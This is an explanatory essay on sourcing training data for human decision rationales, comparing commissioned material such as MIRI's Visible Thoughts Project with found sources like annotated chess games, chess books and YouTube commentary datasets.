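# Found data versus commissioned data for teaching models human decision rationale

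## What a decision rationale is and how one is collected

A decision rationale is a text that explains why a person chose one option over others. The decision may be a chess move, a diagnosis or the placement of a staircase. People leave behind far more decisions than rationales. An archive of chess games contains the moves but usually not the reasons for them. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale* describes the same gap in engineering, where we know what the designers made but often don't know what motivated them or which alternatives they rejected.

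Developers of language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large numbers of examples) want rationales as training material because records of decisions alone leave out the reasoning behind them. They can look for existing rationales, pay people to write new ones, or add reasons to decisions already on record.

Definitions of design rationale differ in how much a text must contain. WPI's *What is Design Rationale?* gives a broad definition that covers the justification for a design decision, the alternatives considered, the tradeoffs and the argument that led to the choice. Lee (1992), in *Design Rationale Management Research*, describes a workshop where Tom Gruber proposed a looser definition, which includes any explanation that answers a question about why a thing is designed the way it is. The looser definition is more useful here because few real texts would contain everything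 in the broad one.

Rationales differ in kind. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) sorts the explanations in language-processing datasets into evidence, proximal mechanisms and procedures. Suppose someone asks why a chess player moved a rook. A circle drawn around an undefended pawn is evidence. "The rook now attacks a pawn that nothing defends" is a proximal mechanism, a partial account of how the facts lead to the choice. "Attack whatever your opponent leaves undefended" is a procedure, a rule a reader can follow without understanding it. Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain anything, because it leaves out how the evidence supports the conclusion.

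### Found data and commissioned data

Found data are records that people made for some other purpose and a developer later reuses for training. A grandmaster's book of annotated games is one example, and researchers have assembled chess commentary datasets from what players post online. Commissioned data are records that people write on request to train a model. For example, the Visible Thoughts Project offered to pay for stories with the storyteller's reasoning written in.

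Social scientists had already made much the same distinction about their own data. In *Readymades and Custommades*, part of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik explains it with two works of art. Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal in 1917, wrote a name on it and called it *Fountain*, which makes it a readymade. Michelangelo's *David* is a custommade, because he spent three years carving the statue he wanted from a block of marble. Researchers who study society through phone logs are using readymade data, while those who write questionnaires are creating custommade data.

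Survey researchers distinguish designed data, which are answers to questions chosen in advance, from organic data, which are traces that search engines, scanners and traffic cameras produce as a by-product. Groves (2011), then director of the US Census Bureau, draws this contrast in *“Designed Data” and “Organic Data”*. Designed data have a high ratio of information to data because the user decided beforehand what to ask. The matching quantity for a source of rationales is its yield, the share that is usable rationale. Groves also worries about gaps in organic data, which he compares to the output of typewriters on which some keys do not work, and nobody knows which. If players never publish notes on the moves they made out of fatigue, collecting more published notes will not supply those rationales.

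Found data, however, may show more accurately what someone believes or does, because no researcher has influenced the record. *AAPOR Report on Big Data* (Japec, Kreuter and colleagues, 2015) makes this point using Sean Taylor's contrast between "found" and "made" data. The general term for this advantage is ecological validity, which is how closely the setting of a dataset matches the real activity it stands for.

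Both Groves and Salganik expected the best results from combining the two kinds of data. In *The blending of readymades and custommades*, from *Bit by Bit*, Salganik argues that good readymades are scarce and that custommades sacrifice scale. One of his examples is a project in which Kenneth Benoit and colleagues had a crowd code existing party manifestos. Adding reasons to recorded decisions has the same structure, with old games or designs in place of the manifestos.

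Machine learning researchers have usually commissioned explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that more than 90% relied on human annotators, including crowdworkers, students, experts and the researchers themselves.

Whether a record is found or commissioned data depends on who is using it. Builders of expert systems, programs that applied rules drawn from human specialists, commissioned interviews with those specialists and watched them work, a practice called knowledge elicitation. Anyone who trains a language model on the same transcripts today is using found data. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a smaller example. Annotators for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, marked the sentences that justified each answer so that its creators could check that every question required more than one sentence.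 Other researchers later reused the marks as explanations.

### Who explains, when, for whom and for what reward

Labeling a text "found" or "commissioned" omits much of what a developer would want to know about it. Lee observed that Gruber's definition raises further questions about who produces the explanation, when, and for what audience. Another question is what reward the writer receives.

Either the decision-maker or an onlooker can write a rationale. The decision-maker may remember how they made the decision, but an onlooker has to infer this from the choice and the situation.

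Timing matters because people can forget their reasoning. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, separate what people say while they are attending to something from what they say about it later. For a decision, a concurrent report is reasoning that someone speaks or writes while making it, and a retrospective report comes afterwards, when the person may have to reconstruct forgotten steps. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that, for decision making, concurrent reports broke down into more segments and gave more insight into the intermediate steps. But in Lee's account of the design workshop, people who reconstruct a rationale afterwards have to reflect and can be more systematic, while elaborate note-taking during the work disrupts the designers.

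Explaining your thinking to a listener can change the thinking itself. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) therefore tell experimenters to have people voice their thoughts without explaining them to anyone. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 this way produces scraps such as "carry the 2" and "let's see". People who have to explain themselves switch to more orderly methods that are easier to communicate, and they often perform better as a result, so their explanations are a poor guide to how they would have thought unobserved. Some settings rule out thinking aloud, such as a chess match, where it would help the opponent. Adriaan de Groot instead gave strong players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move, with no opponent in the room. This setup loses some ecological validity, but Ericsson and Simon report that success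 at the task closely tracks tournament strength.

According to MIT CSAIL, designers leave so few rationales because they find writing them dull and more trouble than it is worth, while someone else gets the benefit. Payment gives the writer a benefit too, but also a reason to satisfy whoever is paying.

The table places seven common sources by these questions. The entries describe the typical case, and exceptions are easy to find.

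| Source | Who explains | When | For whom | For what reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think-aloud transcript | Decision-maker | During | Nobody, by instruction; a researcher records it | Small fee or course credit |
| Player's own annotated game | Decision-maker | Hours to years after | Readers who want to improve | Reputation, sometimes a fee |
| Forum commentary | Onlooker | During a broadcast or after | Other enthusiasts | Enjoyment, standing in the group |
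| Director's commentary track | Decision-maker | Months or years after | People who bought the film | Publicity, sometimes a fee |
| Design postmortem (a team's review of a finished project) | Decision-makers, often as a group | After the project ends | Colleagues and others in the trade | Professional standing, or part of the job |
| Expert-system interview | Decision-maker, prompted by an interviewer | Mostly after, sometimes during a test case | The system's builders | Salary or consulting fee |
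| Paid annotation | Usually an onlooker | Usually after | The client, through written instructions | Pay by the item or the hour |

Think-aloud transcripts and paid annotation are both commissioned, but they differ in every column. A developer would normally find a director's commentary or a player's annotated game rather than commission it, but both have more in common with an expert interview than with forum commentary.

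### How a model trains on a rationale

Supervised fine-tuning is further training of a model to reproduce example outputs. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes training on labelled data as a repeated process: the model guesses, learns whether the guess was right, and adjusts. With text, the guess is a probability for each next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word). For an input x and an example text y₁, y₂, …, the training procedure reduces the loss −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is large when the model gave the actual words a low probability. Raising a word's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces its contribution to the loss from 1.61 to 0.69. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true, so learning to reproduce a reason the player invented afterwards lowers it just as much as learning the real one.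 The honesty of the training material therefore depends on how people collected it.

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model produces each word based on the words before it, so this text can change the answer. The order of the rationale and the move in a training example therefore matters. Given a position x, a rationale r and a move d, a model trained with the rationale first learns p(r | x) and then p(d | x, r), so it reasons before it moves. If the move comes first, the model learns p(d | x) and then p(r | x, d), so its rationale is commentary on a move it has already made. A developer can put the same human text in either place, but a player's thoughts at the board fit naturally before the move, and a critic's remarks fit after it. Developers also get chains of thought from models trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers,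 which doesn't require a person to write down the reasoning.

### One move, four texts

In an invented chess game, White is a pawn ahead but has four minutes left on the clock against Black's twenty. White can trade queens or attack by moving a knight to d5. The knight move wins by force, but White does not see the win and trades queens.

Suppose we could have recorded the player's thoughts at the board: "Knight d5. He takes, I take, queen e1 check, king h2, then... no, can't see it. Four minutes. Queens off, pawn up, fine." A model could learn from this which moves a person looks at, in what order, where they stop calculating, and that this player settled for the queen trade because time was short. The text is poor chess instruction, since a model that imitates it will abandon a winning line.

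A month later the player annotates the game for a club magazine: "I exchanged queens because an extra pawn counts for more in an endgame, and because it ends Black's counterplay." This note could teach a model a sound general principle and give an example of a player applying it. But the player no longer mentions the clock. The player did consider the extra pawn, but the remark about counterplay may be a post-hoc rationalization, a plausible reason made up after the choice. Nobody could tell from the note alone which reasons influenced the move.

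Someone on a forum writes, "Why trade?? The knight just wins, check it with an engine. Bet he got scared of the check." This comment has the best chess analysis of the four, because the commenter used an engine, a program that calculates moves far more deeply than people can. The guess about motive also happens to be close. But the comment is in a thread about the whole game and doesn't give a move number, so a developer first has to work out which move it concerns. Matching each stretch of explanation to the decision it explains is called pairing.

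The last example is a paid annotator, who has the position and a page of instructions and writes: "White is a pawn ahead, and the side with more material usually gains from exchanges. The knight could go to d5, but that allows a check on e1. Trading queens is the safer way to win." A model could learn from this how to lay out an explanation, with a fact, a principle, an alternative and a conclusion, but it could not learn about the four minutes, which the annotator never saw. If the instructions always call for exactly one alternative, the model may learn to mention exactly one whatever the position. That would be an annotation artifact, a pattern that comes from how the annotators worked rather than from chess.

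The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a distinction that helps in sorting these texts. Normative reasons favour an action, while motivating reasons are those for which the person in fact acts. Reducing child obesity might be a good reason for a finance minister to tax sugary drinks, but she might introduce the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar ones. In the chess game, the extra pawn is a normative reason for trading queens, though the forced win after the knight move outweighs it. The player's thoughts are the best record of the motivating reasons. The annotator's reasons are normative, as are most of those in the forum comment. The same fact can be both kinds of reason, as when shortage of time moved the player and was also a fair argument for a simpler position.

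### Better decisions, or human reasons

Which of the four texts is most valuable depends on the developer's goal, and people arguing about found and commissioned data often confuse two goals. One is to make a model perform better, for example by playing stronger chess or diagnosing more accurately. The other is to make it reproduce or predict human reasons, so that, given a chess position and the time left on the clock, it can work out what a person would do and why.

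The published literature comes close to this distinction between improving a model's performance and reproducing human reasons, but doesn't quite draw it. Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for human explanations: extra supervision that helps a model with its task, examples from which it learns to explain its own predictions, and a standard for judging the explanations it gives. Extra supervision is meant to improve performance, while training a model to explain itself can serve either goal. Using human explanations as a standard is closer to reproducing human reasons, although it measures agreement with the reasons people wrote down, which may not be the ones that moved them.

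Tan distinguishes emulation tasks, where human judgment defines the right answer, from discovery tasks, where the answer doesn't depend on human judgment and people may be bad at predicting it, as with the effect of a medical treatment. Choosing a chess move can be either, depending on whether the developer wants the move a human would play or the move that wins. Tan notes that most explanation datasets assume people can give the correct answer, and names game-playing as an exception because players often choose poor actions.

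The two goals call for different tests and sometimes for opposite choices of data. A developer who wants a stronger model can compare its moves with an engine's, and has good reason to discard the queen trade and everything the player thought on the way to it. A false rationale does no harm to this goal if it leads to better moves. A developer who wants to predict people would hide the player's words, have the model predict the move and the reasons, and compare its answers with the player's. The bad move and the muttering about the clock are the most useful data in the file for this test. The developer also has to specify which human reasons the model should predict, because the magazine note is excellent evidence of what players write about their games afterwards but doubtful evidence of what made them move.

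## The case for paying people to write down their reasoning

A novel contains the scene its author settled on but usually nothing about the scenes they tried first. The argument for paying authors to write down their thoughts while they work is that most of those thoughts would otherwise go unrecorded.

A commission also lets the developer choose the form of the record. Writers can give reasons at every step, including steps too dull for anyone to write up unprompted, which fills the kind of gap Groves worried about in organic data. They can write their reasons before they decide, when they have no choice to justify yet. If they all use one format that puts each thought next to the text it led to, matching thoughts to text takes almost no work.

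The developer can also ask the person who knows the answer. *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents* (2025) makes this argument about labels. Skilled annotators can notice that a sentence has two readings, but they can't tell which one the writer meant. The paper cites an experiment on sarcasm in which outside annotators achieved an F1 score of 0.616 when compared with the authors' own account of what they had intended. F1 combines how often the annotators were right when they called something sarcastic with how much of the sarcasm they caught, and a perfect score is 1. Outsiders would probably do worse at reconstructing a whole line of reasoning than at this yes-or-no judgment. This evidence supports asking authors rather than outsiders, but a developer could also ask an author about something they wrote years ago. The case for asking in advance also depends on reasons being better, or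 at least easier to get, when people write them first.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

The clearest attempt to buy such data is the Visible Thoughts Project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, announced it in November 2021 with a budget of $1.2 million. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand. The training might also make them more capable, but that was not the goal.

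MIRI chose text adventure games as the setting. In a "dungeon run", a player types what their character does, and a dungeon master writes what happens next. Language models were already doing the dungeon master's job with modest success. MIRI reasoned that paragraphs of English were among the things models produced best, and that an unusually introspective author could probably explain how they came up with the next paragraph. Each paragraph reflects a decision about where the story should go, and the author's thoughts are the rationale for that decision.

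Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that rely on AI systems having human-readable thoughts. He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted evidence on the extent to which anyone could get a modern system to work through such thoughts.

In each step of a run, the dungeon master writes about 250 words of thoughts and then a "prompt" of about 50 words, which is the passage the player sees. (Elsewhere in machine learning, a prompt is the text someone gives a model.) The player replies with an action of 2 to 20 words, and the dungeon master restates it as part of the story. In its later guide for authors, MIRI added optional short notes after the prompt, to record new facts, and after the action, to work out what the player meant.

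The format separates "Watsonian" thoughts, which are about events inside the story, from "Doylist" thoughts, which are about the story as something an author is making. The names come from Sherlock Holmes. Asked why Holmes met a thief in an alley, Dr Watson would say the thief was walking back from the pub, while Arthur Conan Doyle would say that his characters were stuck and needed a clue. In the original version, writers put Doylist thoughts in parentheses and facts to remember, such as a character's name, in square brackets. They used curly braces for moments when the dungeon master noticed that the story had nowhere obvious to go.

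MIRI's own example shows how much of this a finished story would leave out. The hero, a new student at a magical academy, is on the way to breakfast with a roommate named Lior when somebody shouts in the distance. Before writing Lior's reaction, the dungeon master decides that the shout came from Morven, an aggressive fire mage who has just met a zombie and is about to attack it with fire. Lior recognises the voice and knows about the fire magic but not the zombie, so he will worry that Morven is about to burn something down. The player sees only two or three sentences, in which Lior names Morven and hopes the Academy won't catch fire. A reader could guess some of the dungeon master's reasoning from those sentences, but not that Morven has met a zombie.

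MIRI wanted 10 runs at first and then about 100, each around 1,000 steps long. At 300 words a step, one run comes to 300,000 words, most of them thoughts. MIRI guessed that a skilled author would need about two months to write one run, and that the full set would contain 30 million words and take one author 20 years.

The plan was then to retrain a large existing model such as GPT-3 in two modes. In the first, it would learn to predict the author's next thought from the recent history of the run. In the second, it would learn to predict the next passage of story from that history and the thought. In use, the model would write a thought and then write the story from it. The history had to be recent because models of the time could process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit was one reason for the notes on lasting facts. An organiser explained that if human authors wrote long-range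 notes to themselves, a model might learn to do the same.

Some of the thoughts are therefore written more to help the model than to record what the author was thinking. One note in the example states that Lior is male, which a human author would hardly need to write down. MIRI also asks authors in its guide to show the thoughts of a "simulated dungeon master", so the writer is partly playing a role. This is no problem if the aim is a model whose storytelling people can follow, but a researcher studying how game-masters actually think would have to treat the runs with some care.

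### One person writes the thought, another writes the story

An author who writes both the thought and the passage can easily leave part of the thought unwritten. Two people avoided this in MIRI's sample run by taking turns. One wrote an action, the other a thought, the first a prompt, the second the next action, and so on, so the thought and the prompt that followed it always came from different people. aron, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, credited the technique to Yudkowsky.

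Suppose the first writer had noted only that the shout was Morven's and that Lior was worried. The second writer would have to invent a reason for the worry, and might have Lior fear for Morven's life. The first writer would then see that the fire was missing from the written thought. If one person had written both parts, they would have written the line about the Academy catching fire as intended, and nobody would have noticed that the written thought didn't explain it.

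The second writer works from the history and the thought, the same two inputs the model would have in its second mode. If that writer can't turn the thought into a sensible passage, the model probably can't learn to do so either, except by guessing. Dividing the work between two writers also prevents one kind of post-hoc rationalization, because the person writing the thought hasn't seen the passage it is supposed to explain.

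Having one person write the thoughts and a colleague act on them has a drawback. Ericsson and Simon warned that explaining yourself to a listener changes how you think, and a thought that a colleague has to act on is partly a set of instructions. The resulting thoughts are probably more complete, but less like what would have gone through one author's mind.

MIRI's guide didn't generally require different people to write the thoughts and the prompts. Two authors could share a run, but one would act as the player and the other as the dungeon master, who wrote both the thoughts and the prompts. The thoughts also didn't have to settle every detail. In one example, the dungeon master decides that the hero will meet a magical creature, which becomes a centaur only in the prompt. The author then adds a note that the forest contains centaurs, in case the hero returns. A second writer could also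 have written a prompt from the original thought by choosing a creature themselves.

One participant in the discussion had tried adding thoughts to existing stories, which several people had suggested as a way to save effort, and reported that it was much harder than writing down their own thoughts and then whatever prompt resulted. If 250 of every 300 words are thoughts, an existing story saves at most a sixth of the writing and makes the rest harder. This is one person's experience with fiction, where the annotator has to invent a mental history for somebody else's plot. It may not hold for a chess player going back over their own game.

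### Were the runs too long?

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains openly available language models, liked the general idea but thought MIRI was asking for the wrong thing. Her objections appear under her forum name, StellaAthena, in *All of StellaAthena's Comments + Replies*. A run would fill about 600 pages, while the language models of 2021 could handle no more than 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words or five of MIRI's steps. She also expected a model to learn more from many varied short scripts than from a few long ones.

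The organisers gave three reasons for wanting long runs. The main one was that long runs are easier to write per step. A writer with 1,000 steps can start with zombies attacking a school and make things up along the way, whereas a writer with 100 needs a plot that gets somewhere quickly whatever the player does. The second was that MIRI was preparing for the future AI it feared, which would be able to read a whole book. The third was that users of these games lacked stories that stayed coherent over a long stretch, which short samples couldn't teach.

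Biderman answered that MIRI had overlooked how the work would divide among people. It is easier to find 1,000 people who can write 60 pages than 100 who can write 600, and a writer who gives up halfway loses 30 pages of work instead of 300. Another commenter, plex, added that smaller pieces would let many more people risk some time to find out whether they were good at it. Potential authors also objected that they would have to write for months without knowing whether MIRI would like the result, or whether ten faster writers would have taken the early prizes by then. The organisers partly gave way, saying they would gladly pay in proportion for complete shorter runs.

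Both sides were partly right. Later models could read far longer texts, and in 2024 the commenter Chris_Leong replied to Biderman's original remark, saying it was interesting to see how much had changed. But Biderman's worry about finding enough people to write at that length was closer to what went wrong. The organisers had a good argument that a long run is easier per page, but that doesn't help much if few people will start one.

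### Do people think in this format?

Having all the thoughts in one format is convenient for training, but it may change the thoughts. When aron tried to observe their own thinking as a game-master, much of it wasn't in words, and none of it resembled a bulleted list with brackets. Choosing a bracket for each thought required an extra thought, which went unrecorded and interrupted the writing. aron suggested that MIRI might do better to drop the brackets, collect 50% more data and let the model work out what kind of thought each one was.

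Another participant pointed out that game-masters don't spend equal effort on every move. They plan a great deal at the start, run on habit for long stretches, and think hard at a few critical points. A form with a space for thoughts at every step could hide this variation, while a recording of someone thinking aloud might preserve it. The organisers hoped thoughts would flow more or less freely once authors got used to the format. MIRI later used colours and underlining in its guide to mark the kinds of thought, which looks tidier but still requires authors to sort their thoughts by kind.

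The objection matters most to a developer whose goal is to reproduce human reasons.

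## The case for using records that already exist

People explain many of their decisions without a developer asking them to. Chess players annotate games they have lost, programmers attach a message to each change they make to a program, and doctors publish accounts of how they reached a difficult diagnosis. These decisions mattered to the people who made them, because the player wanted to win and the doctor had a patient to treat, whereas a dungeon master writing for MIRI makes decisions mostly to have something to explain.

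The records are also plentiful. By 2018, chess players had posted about six million words of commentary on a single website for their own purposes. That is about a fifth of what MIRI wanted to commission.

### Natural behaviour as a measure of quality

In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) make an argument about training data of every kind that supports using existing records. They note that nobody agrees on what "high-quality" data are. Some people judge quality by the reputation of the source, and others by statistics such as readability or by how well a model performs after training. Santy and colleagues propose naturalness instead, meaning how closely the data reflect the way people behave in routine activities, such as editing Wikipedia, joining a discussion on Reddit or sharing photographs on Flickr. Naturalness is close to ecological validity,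 but they use it as a measure of quality even when nobody has decided what the data are for.

They think paid work tends to be less natural because payment changes motivation. In a 1973 experiment they cite, Lepper and colleagues divided preschool children who already liked drawing into three groups. One expected a reward for drawing, another got a surprise reward, and the third got nothing. Once the rewards stopped, the children who had expected one chose to draw less than the others. Raters also thought the drawings those children had made for the reward were slightly worse.

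Santy and colleagues believe something similar happens on data-collection platforms. Workers lose interest, so the platform raises pay and tightens its controls. The workers respond by finding quicker ways to finish, which now include handing the task to a language model. Platforms also divide work into tasks that take seconds, which speeds it up but leaves workers little to think about.

This is a good argument against paying crowdworkers to explain hundreds of chess positions on a form. It is weaker against MIRI's plan, since spending two months writing one story is more like the freelance projects that Santy and colleagues say produce better work. They also want new ways of collecting data that people would enjoy, including games, rather than an end to data collection.

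Many found rationales were paid for too. Chess Publishing, whose annotated games appear in two of the datasets below, is a commercial site. But its customers want to understand chess, so an annotator has to write something a player would find useful.

Older found data has another advantage. Santy and colleagues warn that text from language models is flooding the web, which makes it hard to tell whether a recent forum comment is a person's own work. A developer can be much more confident that a person wrote a comment from 2015.

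### What people suggested to MIRI

Several people who read MIRI's announcement in 2021 wondered whether similar data already existed. One suggested "Let's Play" videos, in which someone talks to an audience while playing a video game. The player's speech could serve as a record of their thoughts, and some of the videos already had subtitles, though it might be hard to find a simple enough game. Someone else remembered a booklet of chess games in which the player had explained most of their own moves. To one reader, a published volume of annotated *Star Wars* screenplays seemed much the same.

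Another person asked what MIRI would learn from dungeon runs that it couldn't learn from models already trained on computer code, since programmers' comments show what they intended. This is a good question because programmers often put a comment just before the code it describes. A model trained on the file therefore learns to write the comment before the code, just as MIRI wanted a model to write thoughts before story. But many comments describe what the code does without explaining why the programmer chose to do it that way.

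One objection in the discussion was that MIRI wanted a player's general stream of thought, while an outside commentator mostly supplies motives for particular moves. A participant who had experimented with adding titles and web addresses to training text said that found annotations of that sort are noisier than commissioned ones, but plentiful, varied and almost free.

### Chess players on their own games

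Chess has the best-studied found rationales. For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues collected 11,578 games from GameKnot, a site where members annotate their own games move by move. The games contain 298,008 move-comment pairs, and the comments average about 20 words.

Pairing comments with moves took little work because the site already links them. Some comments cover several moves, and the researchers left those out of their analysis. They also split longer comments into sentences and paired each sentence with the original comment's position and move.

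To find out what the comments were about, two annotators sorted 1,000 of them into six categories. The researchers then trained a simple classifier for most of the categories, based only on the words in each comment, and used a few hand-written rules to find comparisons. A comment can belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of sentences | Accuracy on held-out comments | Example |
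| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the move | 31.4% | 71% | "An attack on the queen" |
| Quality of the move | 8.0% | 90% | "A rook blunder." |
| Comparison with other moves | 3.7% | 77.7% | "At this stage I figured I better move my knight." |
| Plan or rationale | 31.2% | 65% | "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5 and prevent Bb5." |
| State of the game | 12.6% | 87% | "Somehow, the game I should have lost turned around in my favor." |
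| General remark | 29.9% | 78% | "Protect Calvin, Hobbs" |

About a third of the sentences therefore give a plan, a reason or a comparison. If the same share held for whole comments, GameKnot would contain roughly 100,000 rationales. This estimate is rough because the classifier was least accurate on this category. The paper's counts also don't fit its percentages very well. It lists 5,397 comparisons and only 793 comments on quality, although the table shows quality as the more common of the two.

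The boundaries between categories are also loose. *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* lists "Simply getting my rook off that dangerous diagonal" as a description in its appendix, though the comment gives the player's reason for moving the rook. So the true share of rationales could be higher than a third.

A player who annotates their own game made only half the moves in it. The comment "He gets fed up and exchanges Queen for Rook" is about the opponent, and the writer is guessing at the motive just as a forum commenter would. A developer who wants decision-makers' own reasons would have to keep only the comments on the annotator's own moves, which are easy to identify from the move record.

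Jhamtani and colleagues trained their models only on descriptions, quality and comparisons. They left out the other categories, including the rationales, because these varied so much that they thought a model's output would be extremely unlikely to reproduce them well. A later group collected 373,919 comments from an online forum in the same way and made the same choice. Zang, Yu and Wan (2019) did include planning in *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine*, but they wrote that explaining why one move beats the others was still very challenging. The early research on these corpora therefore provides little evidence of how useful their rationales are.

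### Annotated games from many sources

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) gathered much more chess material for *ChessGPT*. Their collection includes 245,000 annotated games from GameKnot, Chess Publishing and several other sources, which yield 1.3 million pairs of a board position and a comment. If these comments are about as long as GameKnot's, they total about 27 million words, close to what MIRI hoped to buy. Feng and colleagues didn't release the games they took from two commercial databases, so other researchers can't get the full collection.

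An annotated game is usually stored in Portable Game Notation, a plain-text format that lists the moves in order and puts comments in braces. To make a training pair, a program replays the game as far as the comment and saves the position. The comment normally comes after the move it explains, so a developer who wants a model to reason before it moves has to swap the two.

Not all of these comments explain a decision someone made. One annotated game that Feng and colleagues print as an example is a lesson on a chess opening. The file has question marks in place of the players' names and begins by asking readers to click a heart if the lesson helped them. Its comments give a teacher's normative reasons, explaining why a player should prefer one move to another. They would be useful for improving a model's chess, but we can learn very little from them about how anyone thinks during a game.

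Feng and colleagues also used transcripts of 83,000 YouTube videos about chess. A video has no file linking words to moves, so they read the position off the screen:

1. An object-detection model finds the chessboard in a frame of the video, and the program rejects any box with the wrong proportions.
2. The program converts the board to grayscale and looks for seven vertical and seven horizontal lines, which divide it into 64 squares.
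3. A classifier identifies the piece on each square, and another step predicts whose turn it is.
4. The program writes the position as a line of text and uses the timestamps to match it with what the narrator is saying.

This produced on the order of a million pairs of uneven quality. In the sample transcript, a narrator recaps a tournament in fragments a few seconds long, such as "takes takes" and "knight f6". Narrators also often move the pieces to show what could have happened, so the position on screen may be one the players never reached. The filter checked only that a video was about chess, so the collection doesn't separate people narrating their own games from people describing somebody else's.

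Even in this collection, annotated games are a small minority. Feng and colleagues also took 17.5 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, or about 70 for every annotated game.

### Chess books

Books contain more careful explanations than forums do, but their text is harder to connect to the moves. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)*, show how much work this can take. They searched Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and found 25 books on chess. They chose Edward Lasker's *Chess Strategy*, partly because it explains moves instead of just listing them and partly because Lasker was a strong player.

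The book uses an old notation that chess programs can't read, so the researchers converted it to the modern one. They also turned the printed diagrams into a standard text format and corrected scanning errors by hand. They looked up the games Lasker discusses in an online database and typed in the ones they couldn't find. The result was 1,164 sentences about 91 games.

Some sentences still don't name the move they are about. Lasker writes that Black seems to have enough protection "with his Knight and Bishop", and leaves the reader to work out the move from the diagram. Other sentences make sense only if the opponent has already replied in a certain way, or describe a move that nobody should play. A human reader can look at the board, but a program needs each clause linked to the position it refers to.

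Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro labelled each sentence according to whether it discusses a move, and then whether it presents the move as good or bad. They didn't try to extract Lasker's reasons. Their corpus shows that a developer can link a textbook to positions, but it is far too small to show how well the method would work across a library. Feng and colleagues avoided the need for links by training on the unpaired text of about 8,000 chess books. A model can learn from an unpaired book as it does from any other text, but it has to infer which position a sentence describes.

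Some books also explain the dull steps, which counters the argument for commissioning that nobody does so unprompted. Irving Chernev's *Logical Chess: Move by Move* comments on every move of every game, including the obvious ones. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) uses 75 positions from six of the book's games to test whether models cover the same points as a human expert. Chernev wrote to teach, though, so a developer gets an onlooker's explanation of each dull move, not the player's.

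### Agadmator-2K

The most careful attempt to pair spoken commentary with moves is a dataset that Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, introduced in September 2026. Agadmator-2K contains 1,900 games from the YouTube channel Agadmator, whose host narrates chess games, most of them by other people. It comes to about 500 hours of video, or 16 minutes a game. Harini and colleagues already had a record of the moves in each game, so they didn't need to read the board off the screen. They paired the narration with the moves in four steps:

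1. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, turns the narration into text.
2. A program matches the times in the video to the list of moves, keeping track of roughly how far through the game the narrator has got.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, labels each stretch of the transcript with the moves it refers to. It can see the full list of moves while it does this.
4. The program keeps a stretch only if the moves come in exactly the same order as in the game. This removes passages where the narrator starts again or jumps around.

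The last step makes the pairing more reliable, but it may throw away some of the best material. At the queen trade in the invented game from earlier, the narrator might say, "Knight d5 just wins here, so why did he trade queens?" This compares the move with a better alternative, as we would want a rationale to do, but the program might reject it because it mentions a move that White never played. Reading the position off the screen would keep the sentence but might pair it with a position that never arose in the game.

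Harini and colleagues used the dataset to train and test models that narrate a whole game. Their main model, LLAMIA, combines a language model with Lc0, a strong chess engine, and receives some of the engine's internal calculations as numbers. They compared it with an otherwise identical model that gets the engine's advice only as text. They set aside 100 games for testing, taken from videos with few views in the hope that existing language models hadn't been trained on them.

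A language model rated the commentary from 0 to 1 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, using the engine's analysis and the real narration as references. LLAMIA scored 0.75, and the version with text advice scored 0.40. GPT-5 scored 0.55 when it could consult the engine and 0.23 when it couldn't.

These scores probably overstate LLAMIA's quality relative to GPT-5's, because LLAMIA was trained with the same rating as its reward and GPT-5 was not. A cruder measure, which counts the words and word pairs shared with the real narration, gave similar results: 58.0 for LLAMIA, 38.0 for GPT-5 with the engine and 33.2 for the version with text advice. Twelve skilled players also preferred LLAMIA's commentary to that version's in 72% of 180 judgments.

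Both versions of the model learned from the same narration, so the difference between them comes from access to the engine and doesn't show whether found narration is better than commissioned narration. A less prominent result is more relevant to the case for found data. Harini and colleagues trained the same language model on the same commentary without an engine, and it scored 0.13, slightly below an untrained model that could consult the engine. At this scale, training on a good narrator's explanations of chess did little for a model that couldn't analyse the positions.

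### How much of it is usable for which goal

Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) kept about 20% of the chess annotations they collected for *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*. They started with about 25,000 from classic books, forums and Chess Publishing. Automatic filters removed poor annotations and any that contradicted a chess engine, such as praise for a blunder, which left 10,000. The researchers then split each annotation into separate points and dropped any annotation that made only one, which left 5,000. Finally, a language model rewrote the points as fluent commentary.

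That yield depends on Kim and colleagues' goal, which was accurate chess commentary. A developer trying to predict human reasons would want to keep the original wording, and also a player's praise for their own blunder, because it shows what the player believed. The same 25,000 annotations could give quite a different yield for this purpose, though some would still be too vague to use.

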